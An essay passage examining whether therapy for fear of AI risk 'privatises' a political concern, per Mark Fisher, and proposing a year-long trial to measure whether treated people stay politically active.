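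The British critic Mark Fisher argued around 2010 that society had "privatised" stress. In his view, people who were miserable because of insecure work were told they had a chemical imbalance or needed better coping skills, so they didn't ask who had made their work insecure. The same could happen with fear of AI. If companies are taking a serious risk with everyone's lives, they would benefit if frightened people went to therapists instead of complaining to politicians.

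This is a good objection to some treatments. A therapist who tries to lower a client's estimate of the danger is giving an opinion about AI as though it were medical care. An AI company that answered an employee's warning by offering counselling would be treating the warning as a symptom. A person whose fear matches their own judgement of the danger doesn't need treatment unless the fear has stopped them from living as they want to.

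This objection is weaker when people themselves consider their fear excessive. Ruth's bad nights put no pressure on any company, and she is no more likely to write to her representative when she is exhausted. Fiske found that activists tend to believe citizens can make a difference, and a person who sees no point in finishing a course may see none in writing a letter either. ACT also involves acting on one's values, so a client who cares about AI policy could leave treatment more active than before.

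Still, fear can win support for a policy, as it may have done in Roniger's experiment, and a campaign might lose some supporters if a treatment calmed thousands of people. Researchers could test this by following treated and untreated people in a trial for a year and counting their letters, donations and meetings as well as their sleepless nights. If the treated people slept better but did less about a danger they still believed in, Fisher's complaint would apply to the treatment.
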